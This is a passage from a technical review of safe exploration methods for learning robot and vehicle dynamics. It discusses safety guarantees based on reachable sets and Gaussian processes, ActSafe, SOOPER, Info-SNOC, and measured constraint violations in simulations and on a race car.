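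For a given sequence of actions, the planner computes the reachable set $\mathcal X_k$, which contains every state the robot could be in after $k$ steps under any plausible weights and any disturbance up to a known size. The weights stay fixed along each possible trajectory, because properties such as the payload's mass don't change partway through. A method that takes the worst case separately at each step lets the weights change between steps, so its reachable sets grow much too large.

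If some plan takes every reachable set past the obstacles and into the goal, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it explores. Leaving out the cost of control, the exploration problem is

$$\max_{u}\;\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell_{\text{info}}(\mu_k,u_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal X_k\subseteq\mathcal X_{\text{free}}\ \text{for all }k,\qquad \mathcal X_N\subseteq\mathcal X_0.$$

Here $\ell_{\text{info}}$ is the usual logarithmic information score, $\mu_k$ is the centre of the reachable set, $\mathcal X_{\text{free}}$ contains the states that satisfy all constraints, and $\mathcal X_0$ is the initial safe set. Every exploration trip must therefore end in $\mathcal X_0$, so that the next one can begin safely.

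The guarantee needs three assumptions:

1. The robot starts in $\mathcal X_0$ and has a controller that can keep it there under any possible payload and disturbance.
2. Some choice of weights reproduces the true dynamics exactly.
3. The initial uncertainty about the weights is large enough to include the true ones with high probability.

Under these assumptions, Lew and colleagues prove that the robot satisfies all its constraints for the entire task with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a risk chosen in advance. As long as the true weights lie in the confidence set, the real trajectory lies in the reachable sets, which the planner has kept away from the obstacles. The robot can fail only if the true weights fall outside the confidence set at some point, which has probability at most $\delta$ however long the task takes. The exploration problem also always has a solution,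 since the robot can stay in $\mathcal X_0$.

They simulated a free-flying space robot carrying payloads of unknown mass and balance past obstacles. The table gives results from 250 random problems with low noise. The first two rows used $\delta = 0.1$, so the guaranteed success rate was at least 90%.

| Method | Avoided obstacles | Met all constraints and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.6% | 93.2% |
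| Same method with random features | 84.0% | 59.6% |
| Mean model, no exploration | 39.6% | 19.6% |

The full method met its safety guarantee, after an average of 2.3 exploration trips. The version with random features did not, even though it used the same planner and had a calibrated prior. Lew and colleagues attribute the failure to the second assumption, because no choice of weights for those features fits the true dynamics well enough for the safety theorem to apply.

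The software also departs from the theorem, because computing the reachable sets exactly is too hard. Instead, the planner simulates 1,000 to 2,500 random combinations of weights and disturbances and uses the region they span, which can be too small. With low noise, the success rate stayed near 93% even when the permitted risk rose from 10% to 50%, and Lew and colleagues suspect most of the failures came from this approximation. They also ran the method on a physical version of the robot, a 16 kg platform with weak thrusters, and report that it was reliable and fast enough for real-time use.

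The theorem guarantees arrival only if a safe plan to the goal eventually exists. It doesn't guarantee that exploration teaches the robot anything. If an obstacle blocks the only route, or the trips never reduce the uncertainty enough, the robot keeps exploring safely near its starting point.

### Learning without resets

In *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (2025), since retitled *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues prove that an agent can stay safe and still finish learning. Their agent learns from one continuous run, whereas earlier methods with comparable guarantees, such as *ActSafe* (2024), work in episodes and need a reset after each.

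The agent models the dynamics with GPs and keeps the set of all dynamics that lie within its confidence intervals. In each round it looks for a plan that meets two conditions:

- Under every plausible version of the dynamics, the plan satisfies the constraints and ends in the safe set.
- Under at least one version, it passes through a state and action where the confidence interval is wider than a threshold $\epsilon_d$.

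The agent carries out the plan, updates the model and plans again from wherever it is in the safe set. When no plan meets both conditions, it stops. It can choose among the plans by scoring them optimistically, much as OpAX does.

As with OpAX, a plan that misses its uncertain target still yields useful data, because the model must have been uncertain somewhere along the way. For this to work, the threshold for planning has to be higher than the precision that the agent wants. Suppose the model's predictions are within $\epsilon_c$ of the truth at every step and the noise is at most $\tilde\eta$. After $h$ steps, the planned and real trajectories can differ by up to

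$$(\epsilon_c+\tilde\eta)\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{h-1}),$$

where $L$ limits how much the dynamics can magnify a small difference in one step. With no noise, $\epsilon_c=0.001$ and 20 steps, the difference is at most 0.009 if $L=0.9$ and at most 0.057 if $L=1.1$. Prajapat and colleagues set $\epsilon_d$ high enough to allow for such differences. For unstable systems, it grows exponentially with the length of the plan. The noise also sets a lower limit on the tolerance that the agent can achieve.

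The theorem states that, with high probability, the agent never violates a constraint and stops after at most $n^*$ rounds, where $n^*$ is the largest $n$ for which

$$\frac{n}{\beta_n\gamma_n}\le\frac{C}{\epsilon_c^2}.$$

Here $\gamma_n$ is the maximum information gain, $\beta_n$ sets the width of the confidence intervals, and $C$ depends on the plan length and the noise. Halving $\epsilon_c$ at least quadruples the permitted number of rounds. The bound is finite only if $\beta_n\gamma_n$ grows more slowly than $n$. This is equivalent to the condition for OpAX, because $\beta_n$ here is the square of the multiplier in that proof.

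Prajapat and colleagues also prove a lower bound for any algorithm that must end with a nearly optimal policy. For the squared-exponential kernel, this bound and their own guarantee both grow like $1/\epsilon^2$ and differ only in the power of a logarithm. That power increases with the number of state dimensions, so the gap can still be large. The gap is larger for Matérn kernels.

For an agent with a single task, *Robust exploration in linear quadratic* (2019) argues that exploration should serve the goal without compromising safe operation. Prajapat and colleagues' second algorithm, SageDynX, does this by comparing the best reward possible under any plausible dynamics with the reward it can guarantee under all of them, and it stops exploring once the two are close. It also replans as soon as it has useful data, and although the agent always has a safe route back, it rarely needs to take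 it.

The experiments compared SageDynX with two other agents in simulated car racing and drone flight, with ten random seeds each. One of these agents did not learn, and the other explored for 500 or 1,000 steps before starting the task. Summed over the whole run, SageDynX's deviation from the path of an agent that knew the true dynamics was about a tenth of the others'. This total included the two-stage agent's exploration steps, so SageDynX's advantage would be smaller if several later tasks used the same model.

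### The starting point, the intervals and the limits

All three designs start from something already known to be safe. Lu and colleagues need a safe action, Lew and colleagues need a set of states and a controller, and Prajapat and colleagues need a safe set in which the agent can steer between any two states under all plausible dynamics. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) also starts with a known set of safe controls and expands it.

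A simulator or old data can sometimes provide the starting point. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses them to obtain a cautious policy that performs poorly but avoids trouble. The agent explores optimistically and falls back on that policy when necessary, and the paper proves that the agent stays safe throughout learning.

An initial safe set may not be necessary. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone et al., 2025) proves safety without a prior model or a backup controller. The method uses a control barrier function, which limits how the system may approach the boundary of the safe region. When the model is too uncertain to certify any action as safe, the method uses this function to direct exploration towards data that will help. The proof still assumes that the true dynamics suit the chosen kernel.

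That kind of assumption is hard to verify, and if it is wrong, the agent can take a large risk while following its safety rule exactly. In the cart example, suppose the drift really varies over a length of 0.3 instead of the assumed 1. After finding no drift at 0 and 0.8, the agent calculates that a test at 1.2 has about a 1.5% chance of sending the cart over the edge. The true chance is about 25%, because a measurement at 0.8 gives little information about the drift at 1.2.

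The proofs also assume the constraints are known. If an agent knows that the platform ends at 1.5 but not that a board at 1.1 is rotten, the proofs don't guarantee that it will avoid the board. Some safe exploration methods learn the constraints from data, but Prajapat and colleagues point out that these methods usually assume the agent can go exactly where it wants to measure, which requires known dynamics.

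Noise also makes safety harder to guarantee. Lew and colleagues and Prajapat and colleagues assume that disturbances never exceed a known size, so their guarantees can hold for an unlimited time. Lu and colleagues assume Gaussian noise, which has no maximum. They can limit the risk for one trajectory, but the risk accumulates over many. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that a strict bound on the noise may make the agent too conservative, and suggest weaker, probabilistic guarantees instead.

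### Safe states that remain unexplored

Even if all the assumptions hold, some safe behaviour remains out of reach. For example, a car approaching a ditch can safely drive slowly and stop at the near side, or drive fast enough to clear the ditch, but at any speed in between it falls in. An agent that starts with slow driving and gradually extends its safe set will never discover the jump. Prajapat and colleagues therefore guarantee exploration only of policies that can be reached from the initial ones through a continuous series of safe policies. They also leave a margin around the constraints, so the agent may not learn to operate right at the limit.

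This can matter for later tasks, because a model of the car could be accurate for every manoeuvre the agent was allowed to try and useless for planning the jump. More cautious settings also slow learning inside the region the agent can explore. Brogat-Motte and colleagues compared three safety thresholds with no threshold and found that the agent gathered information more slowly as the thresholds became stricter.

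An agent can explore more if it avoids only states proven dangerous, rather than all states not proven safe. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) trains a model to judge whether a humanoid can recover from a given state. Its explorer seeks highly uncertain states and avoids only those that the model confidently judges unrecoverable. It can therefore target states that might lead to a fall, which a pessimistic safe set would exclude. The model needs data from these borderline states, but collecting them means accepting falls. The method also starts its exploration runs from states sampled from earlier data, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with a physical humanoid.

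## Measured safety: constraint violations during exploration

A safety proof covers only systems that meet its assumptions, so researchers also test their exploration methods and record constraint violations. An agent can violate a constraint while it collects data, or later, when a planner uses the learned model for a task. Caution can also slow learning. An agent could avoid collisions by never moving, so a low violation count means little unless the agent has also learned something.

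*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) requires every policy the agent runs, not just the last one, to satisfy the safety constraint in every state it visits. Many experiments use a looser rule, which assigns a penalty each time the agent does something unsafe and requires the expected total penalty per episode to stay within a limit $d$.

In *ActSafe*'s tests on Safety-Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with obstacles, the safety budget is 25 per 1,000-step episode. If each step in contact with an obstacle counts as 1 toward the budget, the agent can touch obstacles for 25 steps per episode and still count as safe. The average can also stay within the budget when one episode far exceeds it. For example, 49 episodes with a total of 20 each and one with a total of 200 average 23.6.

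### ActSafe: optimistic exploration within a pessimistic budget

ActSafe plans optimistically, as OpAX does, but adds a cost budget. In each episode it looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\,\max_{f}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,f}\Big[\sum_{t}\|\sigma_{n-1}(s_t,a_t)\|\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{f'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,f'}\Big[\sum_{t}c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d,$$

where $\sigma_{n-1}$ is the model's standard deviation, $c$ is the cost of a step, and $f$ and $f'$ can each be any dynamics the agent still considers plausible. The agent scores a policy with the dynamics that lead to the most uncertainty, but checks the budget with the dynamics that lead to the highest cost. After a fixed number of episodes, it stops exploring and maximises the task reward under the same kind of constraint.

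Exploring for reward alone may not be enough to find the best policy. That policy may be safe in reality but violate the safety constraint under the worst plausible dynamics. An agent that pursues reward only among policies it already considers safe may never collect the data needed to show that this policy is safe too.

In the version the researchers analyse, the agent starts with a set of safe policies. To decide whether to add a new policy, it takes the worst-case cost of a policy already in the set and adds a bound on how much the two policies' costs can differ. If the total is within the budget, the new policy joins the set. Suppose the budget is 25, the safe policy's worst-case cost is 18, and the costs differ by at most 9. The total is 27, so the agent can't use the new policy yet. If more data reduce the safe policy's worst-case cost to 14, the total falls to 23 and the agent can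 add the new policy.

The guarantee is for GP models. It assumes that the dynamics suit the kernel, that the noise is Gaussian, and that the agent has at least one safe policy at the start. With high probability, the expected cost then stays within the budget in every episode. The final policy is also within $\epsilon$ of the best one that the agent can reach in $H$ expansions of its safe set, once the number of episodes $n$ satisfies

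$$\frac{n}{\gamma_n\,\beta_n^4}\;\ge\;\frac{C\,(H+1)\,T^6}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $T$ is the episode length, $\gamma_n$ and $\beta_n$ are the information gain and confidence multiplier from the OpAX bound, and $C$ depends on the noise, the number of state dimensions and the sizes of the reward and cost. Doubling the episode length multiplies the right-hand side by 64. Because $\beta_n^2$ grows like $\gamma_n$, the agent is guaranteed to finish only if $\gamma_n^3$ grows more slowly than $n$, the same strict condition as in Iten and colleagues' proof for continuous-time systems.

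### ActSafe with Gaussian processes

The experiment that tested the theory most closely used a pendulum and a pole on a cart. The pendulum's constraint allowed no rotation faster than a set speed, and the cart's constraint penalised moving too far from the centre. Each agent explored for ten episodes and then used its model to swing the pole up.

ActSafe incurred no cost on either system while it explored. OpAX, which had no constraint, did incur costs, as did a version of ActSafe that checked the budget only under the mean model. The paper plots these costs but does not list their values. Exploring safely lowered ActSafe's swing-up scores below those of the two unsafe agents, but its trajectories still covered the pendulum's permitted states well.

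Even in these two tests, the software departed from the theory. The planner sampled several trajectories for each sequence of actions, treated the one with the highest cost as the worst case, and subtracted a large penalty if that cost exceeded the budget. A small sample can miss the true worst case, although this caused no violations in either test.

### ActSafe with neural world models

For tasks with camera images, the agent uses an ensemble of recurrent world models, much like the one in Plan2Explore. It can no longer search all plausible dynamics for the worst case, so it adds a penalty for disagreement to the predicted cost:

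$$c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|.$$

With a large enough $\lambda$, the penalised cost is at least as high as the true expected cost. The researchers tuned $\lambda$ by experiment, so they can't guarantee that it was large enough. On a physical robot, tuning $\lambda$ could itself violate the safety constraints.

Other parts of the guarantee no longer apply. The calibration assumption is unproven for neural ensembles. The optimiser that keeps each policy within the budget assumes unbiased estimates of the costs and their gradients, which the world model doesn't provide. The agent also has no safe policy to start from. It first collects 200,000 steps of data, equivalent to 200 Safety-Gym episodes, with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. Those steps were less than 5% of the data, but on a real robot they could be the most dangerous part of training.

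After this warm-up, ActSafe violated the Safety-Gym constraints much less than the three comparison methods on tasks that involved reaching a goal, pressing buttons and pushing a box. One of these, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward but violated the constraints much more. When rewards were sparse, ActSafe did much better than an agent that pursued only the reward, and exceeded the safety limit just once. With a more common optimiser, it repeatedly violated the constraints even after the same warm-up, so the disagreement penalty alone doesn't explain its safety record.

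None of these Safety-Gym comparisons included an unconstrained maximum-variance explorer. ActSafe was compared with one, OpAX, on a cart-and-pole task from RWRL, a benchmark that adds real-world difficulties such as safety limits to standard control tasks. The agent earned reward only for balancing the pole near the centre of the track, and the constraint budget was 100 per 1,000-step episode. ActSafe's data were good enough to learn the task after a million steps of exploration, but OpAX's were not. OpAX needed 1.25 million steps, and it broke the constraint in both runs.

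In this case, the constraint made learning faster because it kept ActSafe in the middle of the track, where the reward was, while OpAX spent some of its steps learning about places that didn't matter for the task. It would probably have slowed learning if the reward had been near the boundary.

The researchers also ran both agents on a simulated humanoid that had to walk through a field of poles, with a cost of 1 for each pole it hit and for falling. An existing walking policy controlled the legs, so neither agent had to learn to walk by trying unfamiliar movements. ActSafe had far fewer violations than OpAX and a competitive return.

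In another experiment, the agents first practised for 300,000 steps in a "simulator", then moved to a version of the task with different motors or floor damping. Without both the disagreement penalty and the special optimiser, the agents did not always adapt safely. The penalty sometimes lowered their return on the task.

### Varying the permitted risk

Researchers can measure the price of caution more directly by running the same explorer with several levels of permitted risk. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli did this in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*. Their agent doesn't choose an action at each step, but picks the settings $\theta$ of a whole control sequence, a time $t$ to observe the system, and a time $T$ to end the run. It picks the combination with the highest variance at $(\theta,t)$ that meets two conditions:

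- Until time $T$, the system must be in its safe region with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.
- At time $T$, the system must be somewhere it can be reset from, with probability at least $1-\xi$.

The agent checks both conditions with lower confidence bounds. It then runs the chosen control many times, records where the system ends up, and updates its models of the dynamics, the safety probability and the reset probability.

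The test system was a simulated point moving in a square with sides of 20. Random disturbances were strongest around one spot away from the centre. A control consisted of two directions of acceleration, after which a feedback controller steered the point home. Each run had to end within 2.5 of the centre. Starting from one control known to be safe, the agent explored for 1,000 rounds with each of four settings. The table gives the mean squared error of its predictions for 1,000 controls:

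| Permitted risk, ε = ξ | Error in safety probability | Error in reset probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.701 | 0.692 |
| 0.3 | 0.522 | 0.520 |
| 0.5 | 0.374 | 0.370 |
| No limit | 0.0023 | 0.0024 |

Looser limits sped up information gathering and let the agent try a wider range of controls. Much of the large jump in accuracy between the last two rows probably comes from controls that the cautious agents never tried. Far from its data, the model predicts a safety probability near zero, so the squared error is near one wherever the true probability is near one. A planner that relied on these predictions would reject many harmless controls but rarely accept a dangerous one. For three controls that the strictest agent considered safe, the predicted trajectories closely matched the simulated ones.

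The paper plots the safety and reset probabilities for each setting but gives no overall rate of unsafe runs. The 90% for the strictest setting is therefore a target, not a measured result. The target applies to each moment separately, so the control could meet it even if a fifth of its runs left the square, with a tenth outside at one moment and a different tenth outside at a later one.

The researchers set the width of the confidence bounds by judgement, so the experiment doesn't fully test their theorem. They also estimated each control's probabilities from 200 simulated runs, which meant 200,000 runs for 1,000 controls. The runs took about half an hour on a laptop-class processor, but few physical robots could repeat a movement so many times without wearing out.

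### Info-SNOC: a planned risk and the collisions that followed

*Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Safe Exploration and Learning of Nonlinear Systems* (Nakka, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment that did count failures. The paper introduced a planner called Info-SNOC, which trades control effort against information, measured as the sum of the learned model's standard deviations along the trajectory. The planner also limits the probability of hitting an obstacle, a requirement known as a chance constraint.

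For a flat wall, the planned position must stay at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}}\;\times\;\text{standard deviation}$$

away, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted risk and the standard deviation is that of the position in the direction of the wall. With a risk of 5%, this is 4.4 standard deviations. If the position were known to be Gaussian, 1.6 would be enough. The wider margin holds for every distribution with the same mean and variance, so the planner doesn't have to assume a particular shape.

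Nakka and colleagues simulated a 17 kg spacecraft robot that moves on a flat surface, with thrusters and an unknown amount of friction. The robot first collected 40 data points near its starting position. It then planned routes past obstacles with a permitted risk of 5%, collected new data along them and retrained, for 15 rounds. To see how safe the plans were, the researchers ran 1,000 trials per round with an ordinary tracking controller, in a setting with a wall and one round obstacle:

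| Planner | Collisions in 1,000 trials, first round | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises information, with chance constraints | 365 | 112 |
| Minimises effort, with chance constraints | 97 | 38 |
| Ignores uncertainty | 786 | 563 |

The information-seeking planner collided three to four times as often as the effort-minimising one, even though both had the same constraints. The 5% limit on collision risk applies to each obstacle at each moment, so the risk for a whole trip can be higher. Nakka and colleagues also attribute the collisions to errors in the learned model and to thrusters that were already at full power and couldn't correct the robot's course. Model errors are a bigger problem for a planner that seeks high variance.

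The middle row measures how safe the model is to use after exploration. Collisions on low-effort routes fell by 61% as the data accumulated. Exploration can therefore offset some of its own risk by making later tasks safer, provided the robot survives the first rounds.

For real data collection, the planner's routes go through a safety filter that changes the robot's commands when the robot gets too close to an obstacle. The researchers show 20 filtered trials in which the robot avoided the obstacles. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. A robot that crashed in 14% of trials would still have about a 5% chance of completing 20 in a row without a collision.

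### Measurements from a real car

In 2026, two groups of researchers at ETH Zurich tested newer methods on a remote-controlled race car. The car had to reach a goal behind a barrier of tyres, despite delays in its motors and in the cameras that tracked it. It received 60 commands per second, so a bad decision could quickly lead to a crash.

Wendl and colleagues gave the car a cautious policy from a simulator and let it improve on the track. Before each action, their method, SOOPER, makes a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the car takes that action and then returns to the cautious policy. If this estimate plus the cost so far reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over. Across five runs with different random seeds, the car stayed within its constraint throughout training and ended with about twice the cautious policy's reward.

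SOOPER adds an uncertainty bonus to the task reward. Wendl and colleagues object to ActSafe's separate exploration phase because it spends time on a policy unrelated to the task, and because ActSafe's guarantee allows the agent to perform arbitrarily badly until that phase ends. This objection is weaker if the data are meant for several later tasks.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats exploration as a constraint. The agent maximises reward, but its plan must pass through at least a set amount of uncertainty. If the highest-reward plan already does so, the constraint has no effect. To stay safe, the agent samples several possible dynamics from its model and accepts only policies that meet the cost limit under all of them.

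On a simulated pendulum, this agent reached a good policy sooner than two versions of ActSafe, one that explored without reward for three episodes and one that did so for five. It also stayed within its safety limits on the pendulum and on a cart-and-pole task, while an agent that checked safety only under the mean model violated them on both tasks. The theory can require a very large number of sampled dynamics, but Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice.

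They then trained a neural version on the race car, starting from recorded drives, and measured its cost as the kinetic energy lost in collisions. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a crash that stops the car from 2 metres per second counts four times as much as one from 1 metre per second, whereas a simple count of crashes would treat them as equal. Over three runs, their agent improved on its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit. An agent that used only the average of the ensemble's cost estimates had higher costs during training, so checking every member prevented some real impacts.

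### Comparing the records

The studies measured safety in different ways, and only some included an explorer that was free to seek variance anywhere:

| Study | Measure of safety | Unconstrained maximum-variance explorer | Hardware at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ActSafe* | Cost per episode | Yes, on four tasks | None |
| *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* | Probability of being safe at each moment | Yes, the setting with no limit | None |
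| Nakka and colleagues | Collisions per trial | No | None |
| Wendl and colleagues | Cost per episode | No | Race car |
| Vignola and colleagues | Cost per episode, as energy lost on the real car | No | Race car |

A violation rate per step can look much safer than a rate per episode because risks accumulate. If each step has an independent 0.01% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one over 1,000 steps is 9.5%. A total penalty also may not distinguish one long scrape along a wall from many separate bumps.

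The direct evidence that a safety constraint prevents violations by a maximum-variance explorer comes from simulation. Neither race-car study tested an agent that pursued uncertainty without a constraint, so neither measured how much damage one would do. The main texts of both papers mention no damage to the car, and the other three studies had no hardware to damage. Both cars began with a policy trained to avoid the tyres. An explorer with no task and no such policy would have to discover the danger for itself.
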